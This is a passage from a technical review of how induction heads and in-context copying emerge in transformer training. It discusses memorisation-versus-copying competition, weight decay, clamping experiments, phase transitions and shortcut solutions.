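A simpler explanation for the threshold is that the classifier can store only a limited number of classes, and the network copies when K exceeds that limit. Both explanations predict a sharp switch from memorising to copying as K grows, so observing the switch isn't evidence for one over the other.

In the equations of Nguyen and Reddy, the leftover error of a network that runs out of capacity never reaches zero, so the network must end up copying if training lasts long enough. A network with spare capacity can also end up copying, provided that copying forms before memorising is complete. In practice, changing the context length N can show whether capacity or speed sets the threshold K*. Capacity depends on the classifier and the data it has to store, and neither changes with a longer context. K* should therefore stay the same as N grows if capacity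 sets it, but rise if speed does.

In the experiments, K* rose with N. The classifier on its own could also memorise up to 10,000 classes almost perfectly, so it still had spare capacity at the class count where the transformer switched to copying. For this network, slow memorising clearly explains the switch better than limited capacity does. Nguyen and Reddy do not extend this conclusion to all networks, and capacity could well matter with a smaller classifier or more complicated labels.

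*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a setting with two thresholds. The lower one depends on speed, because memorising slows down as the data become more diverse, while the generalising circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of classes. Having two thresholds means the switch can look like a race in some experiments and a capacity limit in others, which may explain why researchers have disagreed about it.

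### Tests on the original transformer

Of the account's predictions, the relation between the threshold K* and context length N is the hardest to get right by accident. Nguyen and Reddy trained the original one-layer transformer at many combinations of N and K, and located K* for each N by fitting a smooth step to the copying accuracy. They found that K* grew as $N^{1.41}$, against a predicted exponent of 1.43. The prediction came from training a classifier with no attention layer or contexts, so the agreement supports the assumption that the transformer's classifier memorises more or less on its own.

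They measured how long the model takes to learn copying when it cannot memorise, by drawing a fresh set of classes at every training step. For each context length N, they ran about a hundred random starts and recorded when copying accuracy passed 95%. The median time grew in proportion to N. A two-layer transformer gave the same result, with at least 29 starts for each N.

For any given N, a few runs took much longer than the rest. The theory predicts this because the waiting time depends exponentially on the initial matching strength. Starting 0.5 below zero delays copying by 162 units of time, while starting 0.5 above zero brings it forward by only 99. Symmetrically spread starting values therefore produce waiting times with a long tail of delays.

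The same sensitivity splits runs near the threshold into two groups. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 classes that differed only in their random seed. Some learned to copy fairly early and the others did not learn it within about 450,000 steps, with few in between. This gap arises because the clock covers most of its total distance early, while the classifier is still making many errors, and then slowly approaches its limit. A network whose target is below the limit will usually reach that target during the fast part. Only the few networks with targets just below the limit should learn late.

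An experiment with balanced labels removes the weak signal that starts the process. If every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, there is no majority to favour. The part of the loss that depends on the attention layer becomes

$$-\frac{u}{N}\,s_3\left(e^{s_2}-1\right)$$

and both strengths have zero speed at the origin. This is the same kind of saddle that accounts for Reddy's failures when every label is already in the context, and a network that sets off towards negative strengths may never learn to copy.

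Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks for each class count on data with balanced labels. Far fewer of them learned to copy than on ordinary data, and copying became common only at a much higher class count. Even with 31,336 classes, roughly three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned it and some settled on partial solutions. Balancing the labels had removed the gradient that the network depends on.

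### Why copying can fade

The competition account also offers an explanation for why copying faded in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. Memorising continues slowly after copying has formed. Once the copying circuit is no longer useful, it is removed by weight decay, a common training rule that constantly shrinks the weights a little.

After copying has formed, the leftover loss is approximately

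$$m\,e^{-s_3}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,s_3^2$$

where λ is the weight decay on the read-out strength. The quantity m is the average of $e^{-z}$ over the classes, with z the classifier's own score for the correct label. It starts at 1 and falls as the classifier memorises. The factor $e^{-s_3}$ also multiplies the gradient that reaches the classifier, so with a read-out strength of 5, memorising runs at under 1% of the speed it would otherwise have. It does not stop, though.

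Without weight decay, read-out strength keeps growing, ever more slowly, and copying does not fade. With weight decay, it settles where the two terms balance, at $s_3e^{s_3}=m/\lambda$, and follows this balance downwards as m falls. For λ = 0.001 the balance point moves as follows:

| Memorising left to do, m | Read-out strength | Probability of the correct label from copying alone |
|---|---|---|
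| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 52% |

The last rows are rough because the formula assumes a large read-out strength. Copying fades when m drops to about λ. In separate training runs m fell below 0.00001, so a small weight decay is enough to make copying fade if training lasts long enough.

In the one-layer transformer, copying faded when Nguyen and Reddy applied stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the classifier. Stronger decay on attention made copying fade sooner. With very strong decay, the network never learned to copy, and with very weak decay, copying would have taken longer to fade than the runs lasted.

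The theory also predicts that, in these runs, a network that copies well will do worse than guessing on a memorising test, where the query has no copy in the context. A network with a loss of 0.01 on new classes has a read-out strength of about 4.6. On the memorising test, it attends to whichever item most resembles the query and copies that item's label with great confidence. It is wrong half the time, and each wrong answer has a loss of about 4.6, so its average loss should be about 2.3, compared with 0.69 for guessing. After copying has faded, the same relation should hold with the two tests swapped. In the runs where copying faded, the measured losses closely matched both predictions.

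The model's copying fades because weight decay acts unequally on the two parts. In a large network, a single weight-decay setting applies to every part, and Nguyen and Reddy say this makes its effect on separate circuits hard to disentangle. For instance, if the attention output passes through the classifier, stronger decay on the classifier may slow both memorising and copying. Their result shows how copying can fade, but not whether it fades this way in Singh and colleagues' 12-layer networks.

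Fading also appears in a model with quite different data. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents generated from a mixture of hidden topics, where a network can either infer the topic from the text or specialise in the topics it saw in training. Above a threshold number of topics, the network learns the in-context solution first, keeps it for longer when there are more topics, and then replaces it with the specialised solution. The one-layer model goes through the same sequence, so fading is less likely to be a peculiarity of the item-label task.

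### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) criticises Nguyen and Reddy for observing a competition between memorising and copying and then building equations that presuppose it. The paper proposes instead that the competition arises because training trades off a solution's loss against its complexity. A memorised table fits the training data well but gets more complex with every class, while a copying rule is equally simple for any number of classes.

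The criticism is only partly fair. The equations assume two separate parts whose scores add up, and competition follows because any two parts that share a loss will reduce each other's gradients. They do also assume that there are exactly two solutions and that each has its own part of the network. The trade-off between loss and complexity gives a reason why more classes should favour copying in general, whereas the rate equations give a numerical threshold for one particular network. Both could be right, since memorising may be slower to learn because it is more complex.

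### The same competition in a two-layer head

The one-layer model leaves out the previous-token step, so it can't show that the competition works the same way for a full induction head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat et al., 2026) studies this question in a transformer with two attention layers, where items and labels are separate tokens.

In their data, the network sees several pairs of tokens and has to complete the last one from its first token, the query. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, like a first name that usually goes with one surname, so a network can memorise them. Rare tokens get a new random vector in every sequence, so it can't memorise anything about them. The query is rare with probability $f_r$. If it is common, its partner in the context differs from the usual one with probability $f_v$, as when "Alan" precedes a surname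 other than "Turing". Copying the partner from the context works on all of these sequences, while memorising works only when the query is common and has its usual partner.

As in their 2025 analysis, the researchers use the symmetries of the data to reduce the weights to a few numbers. These symmetries are exchanging one common pair for another and shifting the positions of the pairs. They leave only four matches that a layer can learn: a token with itself, a token with its partner, a position with itself, and a position with the one before it. The first layer can make each match in one way. The second layer can make each in four ways, because it can build its queries and its keys either from the original tokens or from what the first layer retrieved, which gives 16 combinations. The output layer has eight options, because it can read from four sources and predict either the token it reads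 or that token's partner. The total is 28 numbers, and a network that starts with weights of this form keeps them in this form throughout training.

Only four of the 28 grew noticeably in training. Three are the previous-token, matching and read-out strengths of an induction head. The fourth is a memorising strength, which maps the current token straight to its usual partner. To check what each one does, Musat and colleagues removed everything except selected strengths from a trained network and tested what was left:

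| Strengths kept | Copying accuracy | Memorising accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (untouched network) | 77% | 22% |
| The four that grew | 76% | 14% |
| Previous-token, matching, read-out | 75% | 10% |
| Memorising only | 1% | 99% |
| Matching and read-out | 3% | 0% |
| Previous-token and read-out | 5% | 0% |
| Previous-token and matching | 0% | 6% |

Copying collapses if any of its three strengths is missing. In the second column, the memorising strength reaches 99% alone but only 22% inside the full network. On the memorising test the right partner is absent from the context, and the induction head probably retrieves some other token strongly enough to outweigh the memorised answer. This would be the same effect that made the one-layer network's memorising loss so poor after it had learned to copy.

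Training only these four strengths, by resetting all the others after every step, gave nearly the same learning curves as training the whole network. The network was small and learned the task within 250 steps, with 16 common tokens, 64 rare tokens and four pairs per sequence.

### How much memorising slows the head

Memorising developed first in these runs. The memorising strength is a single direct route from the current token to the answer, whereas copying needs three strengths that depend on one another. Musat and colleagues prove that once memorising is complete, the average gradient on the induction head shrinks by the factor

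$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

which is the share of the training data that memorising gets wrong. With $f_r$ = 0.1 and $f_v$ = 0.2 the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If it applied during the whole plateau, the head would take about 3.6 times as long to form as it would on data with nothing to memorise.

The proof splits the queries into three groups. For common queries with their usual partner, the memorised answer is already right, so the error is close to zero and the head gets no gradient from them. Rare queries have no memorised partner, so their gradient is the same as before. For common queries with an unusual partner, memorising raises the score of a wrong token. With a large vocabulary, though, the correct token already had almost no probability, so losing a little more hardly changes the gradient.

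The factor plays the same role as the leftover error u in the one-layer model, but it has a lower limit. When every query is common and always has its usual partner, $f_r$ and $f_v$ are both zero and so is the factor. If memorising finishes first, the head then never forms, just as below K*. If some queries are rare or have unusual partners, some gradient remains, so the head can form late but should still form. The class count then affects when copying appears but not whether it does. This fits Reddy's finding that networks learned to copy when some of the training sequences contained new classes. Copying should also persist on such data, because it is still needed.

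The theorem does not include the number of classes, so it gives no threshold for that number. It describes the gradient after memorising is complete, whereas the number of classes would affect how long memorising takes. Memorising is also much easier in this network, which only has to learn a linear map between orthogonal vectors, than in a classifier where many random items share two labels.

The factor is exact only when memorising is fully saturated and the vocabulary is very large, and it assumes that the query's usual partner does not appear by chance elsewhere in the context. Musat and colleagues estimate the error from such coincidences as roughly the number of pairs times the share of common tokens, divided by the number of common tokens. With four pairs, 90% common tokens and a common vocabulary of 16, the error is roughly 0.2, nearly as large as the predicted factor of 0.28. With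 a small vocabulary, the formula is therefore least reliable where memorising should suppress the head most strongly. The networks in their main experiment drew 90% of their tokens from the rare ones, which makes the factor 0.9 and the slowdown slight.

### What repetition does to the race

Repetition affects the other side of the competition. In long contexts, B copies multiply the gradient on the induction head by B. The theorem's proof relies on each copy sending the same signal through the head, while the signals from unrelated pairs average to zero. The copies interact only by sharing the query's attention, which changes the result by a relative amount of order B/N. This is around 4% with 100 pairs and four copies. With eight pairs and three copies, as in Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences, it is around 40%, which is too large for the theorem to be of much use.

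The two factors multiply. In the example with a suppression of 0.28, four copies of the relevant pair would bring the gradient to 1.12 times what a network that doesn't memorise gets from one copy, so moderate burstiness could offset the effect of memorising most of the data. In the one-layer model's threshold formula, a gradient B times as large means that copying forms in 1/B of the time, and each doubling of burstiness would lower K* by a factor of about 2.7. Neither paper tests this combination, but the predicted direction agrees with Chan and colleagues' results.

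### What the proof takes for granted

The theorems assume an idealised network. Token and position vectors are exactly orthogonal, each head writes into its own reserved directions through fixed matrices, and a single matrix replaces the query and key matrices. Training follows the average gradient over all possible data. Musat and colleagues extend the symmetry argument to feed-forward layers and normalisation under extra conditions on their weights, but only sketch it for learnable value matrices.

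The 28 numbers also describe a network completely only if its weights start in that form, and the random starting weights of an ordinary network almost certainly do not have it. Musat and colleagues prove that weights that start in this form keep it throughout training, but they show only by experiment that random weights move towards it. Without a proof, larger networks or networks trained on noisier data might not behave in the same way.

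### When several heads compete

Deeper networks can build an induction head in more than one way, since the previous-token step and the matching step can sit in any two different layers. A network with three layers of one head each has three possible versions. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks on data containing only rare tokens, so that memorising could not interfere. They varied the starting size of two matching strengths, one for the version in layers 1 and 2 and one for the version in layers 2 and 3, and recorded which version formed.

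The outcome changed sharply at certain starting values, much as the one-layer network's seeds split near K*. The version with the larger starting strength did not always win, because the outcome also depends on the starting values of circuits that never form. The version in layers 1 and 2 formed only when its own matching strength and that of its rival in layers 2 and 3 both started large. A likely reason is that the version in layers 2 and 3 competes for the third layer with the version in layers 1 and 3, and weakening the latter makes it easier for the version in layers 1 and 2 to form. The boundary between the versions in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 was gradual. These two share the same previous-token step in the first layer and help each other.

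## What makes the jump sudden

Competition with memorising determines whether copying appears, but copying also appears suddenly when there is nothing to memorise. Researchers offer four explanations for the jump. It may come from nested exponentials in the loss, as in the nested-logit formula. It may come from having several parts that are each useless without the others, regardless of the functions that connect them. It may be the end of a slow escape from uniform attention. Or it may be a phase transition as in physics, where the best solution itself changes discontinuously, as when water freezes.

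All four explanations predict a plateau followed by a drop, so a loss curve alone can't separate them, but they make different predictions about interventions. If the parts depend on each other, the jump should shrink whenever an experimenter supplies one of them ready-made, and vanish when only one is left to learn. If the exponentials matter, replacing softmax with a linear function should soften the jump, and a single part acting through a softmax could still speed up sharply. If the network is escaping from uniform attention, short contexts should have short plateaus. If the jump is a phase transition, the head should be the best solution just above a critical amount of data but not just below it, however long training lasts.

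### Supplying parts of the head from the start

*What needs to go right for an induction head* tested the dependence between parts in transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, then a query matching one of them. The characters came from a set of 50, and each sequence drew two of five labels at random, so the network could not memorise any character's label. The loss stalled at ln 2, the value reached by splitting probability evenly between the two labels in the context, and then fell until accuracy reached 99.99%. The trained network also handled 100 characters it had never seen.

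Clamping fixes chosen activations at the values a finished induction head would produce, from the first training step, while gradient descent trains everything else. The remaining parts can then learn without being delayed by the clamped ones. Reddy's progress measures track a part during normal training, when it still depends on the other parts. A part that would learn smoothly alone therefore appears to jump, because its learning is delayed until the others have formed.

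The group clamped activations because freezing weights worked badly. When they put one network's trained first layer into a new network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. With different starting weights, first layers write the same information to different directions in the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read.

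They explain the expected result with a toy model, in which gradient descent learns three vectors whose product must match a target. Reduced to one number per vector, the model is

$$\text{loss}=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad \dot a=(1-abc)\,bc$$

and likewise for b and c. If all three start at 0.01, they need about 98 units of time to reach ½. With c fixed at 1, a and b need about 4. With b and c both fixed, a needs 0.7 and follows a plain exponential curve with no plateau. There is no softmax anywhere in this model, so a product of parts is enough to produce a long plateau and a fast drop.

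The clamped transformers behaved much like the toy model. These runs had only one active second-layer head, and the previous-token attention, matching and copying all had to serve it.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | what the first layer writes, matching, copying | nearly unchanged |
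| The whole first layer | matching and copying | a jump remains, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | the first layer and matching | small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Second-layer attention to the correct label | copying | smooth exponential, no plateau |
| The first layer and copying | matching | close to a smooth exponential |

(The standard runs covered about a million sequences, so these "iterations" probably count sequences and not batches.)

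The group concludes that three parts interact: the first layer, matching, and copying the retrieved label to the output. These correspond closely to previous-token, matching and read-out strength. Supplying the copying step shortened the drop about as much as supplying the whole first layer did, although many researchers had assumed that copying was easy and that finding the right token was the hard part.

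The second row of the table doesn't fit the nested-logit formula well. In the formula, the first layer only has to attend to the previous token, because the buffer exists from the outset. In the transformer, supplying that attention pattern hardly changed the curve, but also supplying the layer's output changed it a lot. Getting the previous token into directions that the second layer can read seems to be at least as much of a bottleneck as attending to it. The size of this effect is uncertain because the first-layer clamp also separated the two kinds of information that a real residual stream mixes, which makes the rest of the task easier.

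Another experiment supplied imperfect attention, such as 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. Learning stayed smooth but slowed as the supplied head got weaker, and the usual jump returned when the head favoured neither label. Learning was also smooth with a head that attended only to the wrong label. The network copied both labels and subtracted the wrong one, a strategy that sometimes appeared in ordinary training when there were only two labels in total. In that case, every label is already in the context, and the nested-logit formula has a second way to reduce the loss, with negative matching and read-out strengths.

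### How many heads the jump needs

When all eight second-layer heads were active, each came to favour the correct label to some degree. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy on its own, as did the other seven together. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference because the others compensated for it, so that result alone would have been misleading.

The group then trained eight networks, each with only one second-layer head active throughout. All eight learned the task with an abrupt drop, but later than the full network did. Extra heads therefore make the jump happen earlier but do not cause it.

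The first-layer heads also had different roles. Three attended to the previous token, and two of these supported more than one second-layer head. The other five mainly helped the second layer copy labels. Forcing all eight to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because those five no longer helped with copying.

### Classes delay matching, labels delay copying

Increasing the number of classes or labels delayed the jump, and clamping showed which part of the circuit each change slowed. More classes slowed the learning of matching when the first layer and copying were supplied, but did not affect copying when matching was supplied. More labels slowed copying but not matching. When only the first layer was supplied, so that matching and copying developed together, both changes delayed learning and their separate effects could no longer be distinguished.

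The three-part division held across five random starting points. The delays held for most of them, although networks with 15 labels sometimes learned as fast as networks with 10.

Here the nested-logit formula wrongly predicts that more labels speed up the start. For two pairs, its initial slope on read-out strength is 0.12 with five labels and 0.17 with 15. The formula treats read-out as a single number that every sequence improves, but a real output layer has to learn each label separately, and with 15 labels each is the right answer a third as often as with five. The associative-memory account includes this effect, because its score for each stored pair shrinks as the vocabulary grows. The group suggests that language models with large vocabularies may form induction heads later for the same reason.

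### Why two pairs are a weak test of attention

These sequences are so short that an untrained query already puts about a fifth of its attention on the correct label, yet a plateau still appeared. Plateaus therefore don't require long contexts, although long contexts can make them much longer.

The short context also makes it hard to judge the role of the softmax. If the first layer is finished, read-out strength is 8, and only matching strength is left to learn, the nested-logit formula with 32 pairs gives a gradient on matching strength that rises from 0.12 at the start to about 0.7 when matching strength reaches 2. Learning therefore accelerates even though only one part is left to learn. With two pairs, the gradient is largest at the start and then declines, so the curve should be smooth, and the observed curve was.

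The copying clamp further weakens the test because it feeds the head's raw matching scores for the two labels straight to the output, bypassing the softmax that would normally spread attention over all five tokens. The clamped runs show that interacting parts are enough to cause a jump, but not what the softmax's exponentials would add in a context of realistic length. Repeating the last row of the table with 32 pairs and the ordinary softmax would separate the two explanations.

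### Phase transitions and fast smooth changes

In physics, a phase transition occurs when a measurable quantity or its slope jumps as a control parameter, such as temperature, passes a critical value. A crossover is a rapid but smooth change. Strictly, phase transitions happen only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Every finite system changes smoothly, so a steep curve from one network is compatible with either a phase transition or a crossover.

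Muşat and colleagues found that the head forms after a time proportional to N², but Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that a formation time doesn't show whether the change is sudden. For example, a gradual network and an abrupt one could both take N² steps to form a head, where N is the number of pairs, while the change itself takes a fifth of that time in the gradual network and N steps in the abrupt one. With 32 pairs, both form the head after 1,024 steps, but the change takes 205 steps in the gradual network and 32 in the abrupt one. With 128 pairs, both take 16,384 steps, and the change takes about 3,300 steps in the gradual network and 128 in the abrupt one. As N grows, only the abrupt network's curve approaches a step when time is measured as a fraction of the formation time.

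Even that kind of sharpening would not show that the best solution had changed. In the one-layer diluted-attention model with 64 dimensions, the wait before the drop grows from about 640 units of time for 64 tokens to 5,100 for 512. Once attention has concentrated on the relevant token, the output weights approach their final values with a time constant of 64 units in both cases. The drop therefore looks steeper relative to the wait as the number of tokens grows, although attending to the relevant token was always the best solution.

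The parameter that drives the change also matters. *Phase Transitions in Attention* varies the amount of training data. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) keeps the training budget fixed and derives a transition in a modified single-layer head as the strength of a coupling in its attention formula varies. It warns against equating this transition with the sudden appearance of induction heads during training.

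Sharp changes are not universal in attention either. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked attention sinks, heads that focus their attention on the first token, in language models with about a billion parameters. The sinks emerged sharply in one model. They emerged gradually in a second model that had the same training data but passed each token through only some of its feed-forward parts, and in a third that was the same type as the first but had different training data. This suggests that data and architecture together determine how abrupt such a change is, although the evidence comes from sinks and not induction heads.

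### A first layer that jumps with the amount of data

Lavie and colleagues study only the first step of an induction head. A single attention head reads 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output the previous token at each position. The loss is the squared error on this output, so the head can reduce it without a second layer.

One theory uses a Bayesian calculation to find the most probable attention pattern given the training data. Before any data arrive, the calculation treats small weights as more probable, which penalises large weights much as weight decay does. Each training sequence then favours patterns that predict it well. By averaging over all the weights that produce the same pattern, the theory gives each pattern a score, and the pattern with the lowest score is the most probable.

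Symmetry restricts the possible attention patterns to mixtures of uniform attention and attention to the previous token. The amounts of each are the theory's order parameters, which are quantities that distinguish the phases of a system, as magnetisation distinguishes magnetised from unmagnetised iron. With softmax, the attention weights must sum to one, so only the amount of previous-token attention can vary freely.

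Let Δ be the score lead of the previous token over the others, A its share of attention, and T the sequence length. Up to constants, the cost with softmax is

$$\text{cost}=\Delta^2-\lambda\,\frac{A^2}{A^2+\frac{(1-A)^2}{T-1}+\kappa},\qquad A=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+T-1}$$

where λ grows in proportion to the number of training sequences, and κ is a noise term that shrinks as data accumulate. The table uses T = 25 and, for illustration, holds κ at 0.2. Costs are relative to uniform attention.

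| Score lead Δ | Attention to the previous token | Cost with λ = 16 | Cost with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 46% | 1.20 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 69% | 4.86 | 2.07 |

With λ = 16, staying close to uniform attention is best. With λ = 20, a lead of about 3 is best, but a lead of 1 is still worse than none. Even a small lead incurs the penalty, while the benefit arrives only once the exponential has raised the previous token's share appreciably. The objective therefore has two local minima with a hump between them, and as data accumulate the lowest point switches from one to the other without passing through the values in between. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

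In the experiments, softmax attention stayed uniform up to about 300 training sequences, and the loss then dropped abruptly as the previous-token pattern appeared. For long sequences of length T, the theory predicts a data threshold proportional to T ln²T, so doubling the length somewhat more than doubles the data needed.

Linear attention behaved differently on the same task. Without a softmax, its weights need not sum to one, and with very little data the best choice is to use no context at all. As the amount of data increases, uniform attention grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. The predicted threshold is about 23 sequences, while the reported experimental value is about 100. The previous-token pattern grows later and, in theory, becomes favourable at roughly 320 sequences. This later change is a smooth crossover because there is no symmetry left to break.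 Reversing the signs of both order parameters leaves the cost unchanged, but the network already settles on one sign when uniform attention starts to grow. The loss therefore falls early, levels off, and then declines slowly.

Only the attention function differs between the two versions, so this comparison is the most direct evidence that the softmax contributes to the abruptness. A linear head still multiplies attention weights by output weights, as in the toy model, but it did not jump discontinuously to copying.

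### How far the theory reaches

The calculation finds the best solution, which training may not reach. With softmax attention, all ten networks at each amount of data did reach it. With linear attention, some got stuck at a higher loss, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison based on loss alone. The remaining networks closely followed the predicted order parameters. The theory also assumes very wide networks and strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In its formula, the threshold shrinks as weight decay weakens, so a network trained with little or no weight decay may have no noticeable threshold.

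In a single training run, the loss first falls towards the level of guessing among the context labels, and read-out strength grows, before copying suddenly begins. Measurements taken during the run may therefore give warning of the jump. Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning, which holds when comparing finished networks trained on more and more data.

The explanation for a jump within a single run must also involve time, because every curve in the table of clamping experiments used the same amount of data. A data threshold could determine whether a head is worth forming, but it doesn't explain why a network that eventually forms one does so suddenly after a delay. A theory of the first layer can't explain the whole jump either, because a jump lasting 75,000 iterations remained when the entire first layer was supplied.

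### Which explanations survive clamping

The best-supported explanation for the sudden jump is that the parts of an induction head depend on each other. The jump remained whenever the network still had to learn at least two of the three parts, but the curve was nearly exponential when only matching or only copying was left. These results are strong evidence against attributing the jump to a single difficult step, particularly the discovery of previous-token attention.

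Stacked exponentials remain a plausible reason why the drop is steep. The nested-logit formula contains the same dependence between parts, and it matches most of the clamped curves, apart from the small effect of supplying previous-token attention. But the toy model shows that a plateau and a drop can occur without exponentials, and the clamping experiments used contexts too short to reveal how much exponentials add. The comparison of softmax with linear attention suggests that they add a good deal, at least when the amount of data varies.

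Escape from uniform attention remains a plausible explanation for the length of the wait before the jump, since the wait grows steeply with context length. It is a less convincing explanation for why the jump is sudden, because the jump appeared when uniform attention already gave the correct label a fifth of the weight.

The clamping experiments leave the phase-transition account largely untested. Lavie and colleagues predict a discontinuity for the first layer, but no clamped run trained that layer alone, with matching and copying both supplied. Training it this way on different numbers of sequences would show whether it learns smoothly, as the other two parts do, or still needs a threshold amount of data.

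## Whether a simpler rule learned first helps or delays the head

While the parts of an induction head are still too weak to work together, the network usually follows some simpler rule, and researchers disagree about whether this helps or delays the head. In Reddy's account it helps, because learning to guess among the labels in the context increases read-out strength, which then makes matching strength start to grow. Reddy calls this an intrinsic curriculum, meaning that the network learns an easier task hidden inside the harder one, and suggests that a cascade of such steps might explain why large language models acquire some abilities suddenly. But Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a different copying task and concluded that the simpler solution probably diverts the network and delays the head.

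Language models learn simple rules first, but that order alone doesn't show whether those rules help or delay the induction head. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, cites evidence that models' predictions follow overall word frequencies very early in training, and that models also learn early which word tends to follow which. It adds that the real bias may be towards patterns that are very common in the data, rather than simple ones. To find out whether an early rule affects the head, researchers have to remove that rule and see when the head forms.

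### Three stages on random Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Every sequence had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of two or three and, as in the task of Nichani and colleagues, came from a new random table that the network had to estimate from the context. The best estimate of the probability that token j follows token i is

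$$\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is how many times j has followed i so far, $n_i$ is how many times anything has followed i, and k is the size of the vocabulary. If B has followed A in seven cases out of eight and there are two tokens, the estimate is 8/10. Edelman and colleagues call a head that computes this a statistical induction head.

They compared the network's predictions throughout training with three fixed strategies. At first the network gave every token the same probability. Its loss then dropped quickly to the level of a rule that counts how often each token has occurred in the sequence and ignores their order. The loss stayed near that level for a long time, then quickly dropped again, close to that of the best possible predictions, and the attention patterns of an induction head appeared. One-layer networks never did noticeably better than the frequency rule, even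 when trained eight times as long. On sequences where each token depends on the two before it, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages instead of three.

The frequency rule achieves only part of the possible improvement over guessing evenly. For two tokens and a long context, the average loss is 0.69 when guessing evenly, 0.56 with the frequency rule, and 0.48 with the true probabilities.

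### What the frequency rule does to the two layers

To see how the rule might interfere with the head, Edelman and colleagues analysed a model without softmax. If the current token is $x_p$, the score for predicting token i is

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{t\le p,\;x_t=i}\;\sum_{m\ge0} r_m\,M_{x_p,\,x_{t-m}}$$

The numbers $r_m$ represent the first layer and set how much weight it gives to the token m places back. The matrix M represents the matching step in the second layer. The score counts how often i has followed the current token, as an induction head should, when $r_1 = 1$, all other $r_m$ are zero, and M is the identity matrix. It counts how often i has occurred, regardless of the token before it, when only $r_0$ is nonzero and every entry of M is the same. The two rules therefore need different values of the same weights.

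Training starts with all the weights equal. The first gradient step raises the diagonal entries of M, which match a token with itself, about four times as much as the others, as the head requires. The same step favours $r_0$ over every other $r_m$ and does not single out $r_1$, which takes the lead only at the second step, when M already favours matches. If M changes slowly, the model therefore spends a while with a nearly flat M and a first layer that favours the current token, and this combination is the frequency rule. Edelman and colleagues believe that something similar causes the plateau in the transformer.

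The calculation also predicts that the weights for attending three, five and other larger odd numbers of places back should grow, although they are useless to the finished head. The researchers found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop. It agrees with the gradient that Nichani and colleagues derived, which is zero for the token two places back and positive for the token three places back.

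I would expect a convincing mechanism to reproduce the plateau, and this one doesn't quite.

The simplified model can represent the frequency rule but spent little or no time using it during training. The frequency signal also helps this model learn. The first gradient on M grows with the square of the sequence length on ordinary chains, but only a little faster than the length itself on chains where all tokens are equally common in the long run. Edelman and colleagues' proof that two gradient steps can reach the right solution uses ordinary chains in the first step to align M, then chains with equal frequencies in the second to teach the first layer to look one place back.

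### Taking the frequency rule away

The main evidence that a simpler rule delays the head comes from experiments in which Edelman and colleagues gradually varied two-token training data between two extremes. At one extreme, the next token hardly depends on the current one, so there is little to learn beyond token frequencies. At the other, the two tokens are about equally likely to repeat, so they are about equally common in the long run and counting them is almost useless. The researchers tested every network on ordinary chains. The networks trained on data with little frequency signal learned much faster and had no long plateau, although the paper gives no figure for the speed-up.

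The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change also makes neighbouring tokens depend more on each other. In a chain with two tokens that repeat with probabilities a and b, the correlation between neighbours is a + b − 1. Its square averages 1/6 when a and b are drawn independently, as in ordinary chains, and 1/3 when they are equal. In the analysis by Nichani and colleagues, this square sets the first layer's gradient towards the previous token. That gradient is therefore about twice as strong in data without a frequency signal, even for a network that would never have learned the frequency rule. At the other extreme the square is close to zero, so the head should form slowly whether or not the network learns the frequency rule first.

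### A shortcut that takes the head's place

A simpler rule learned early can prevent a working induction head from forming, not just delay it. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that an induction head solves perfectly but that can leave a network without a working one.

Each training sequence consists of some irrelevant tokens, a trigger, an output token, the same number of irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again. The network then has to give the output token. An induction head can copy it, but because the two irrelevant stretches are equally long, the output is always halfway through the sequence, and a network can also learn to copy from that position. With five irrelevant tokens in each stretch, the output is at position 7 and the second trigger at position 13, so the network can learn "from position 13, read position 7". This positional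 shortcut gets every training sequence right but fails when the stretches differ in length. With two irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and eight after the output, the second trigger is still at position 13, but the output is at position 4.

Kawata and colleagues analyse a single attention layer whose input at each position already includes a buffer holding the previous token, so the network only has to learn matching. As in the associative-memory account, one gradient step stores a list of pairs. Some pairs link the second trigger's position to the output's position, one for each sequence length. Others link a trigger to a buffer containing the same trigger, one for each trigger token. Both kinds of pair add to the same attention scores, so the stronger kind determines where the network attends.

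Which kind wins depends on how varied the lengths are. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with $\ell$ irrelevant tokens in each stretch. The paper's measure, the max-sum ratio, is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

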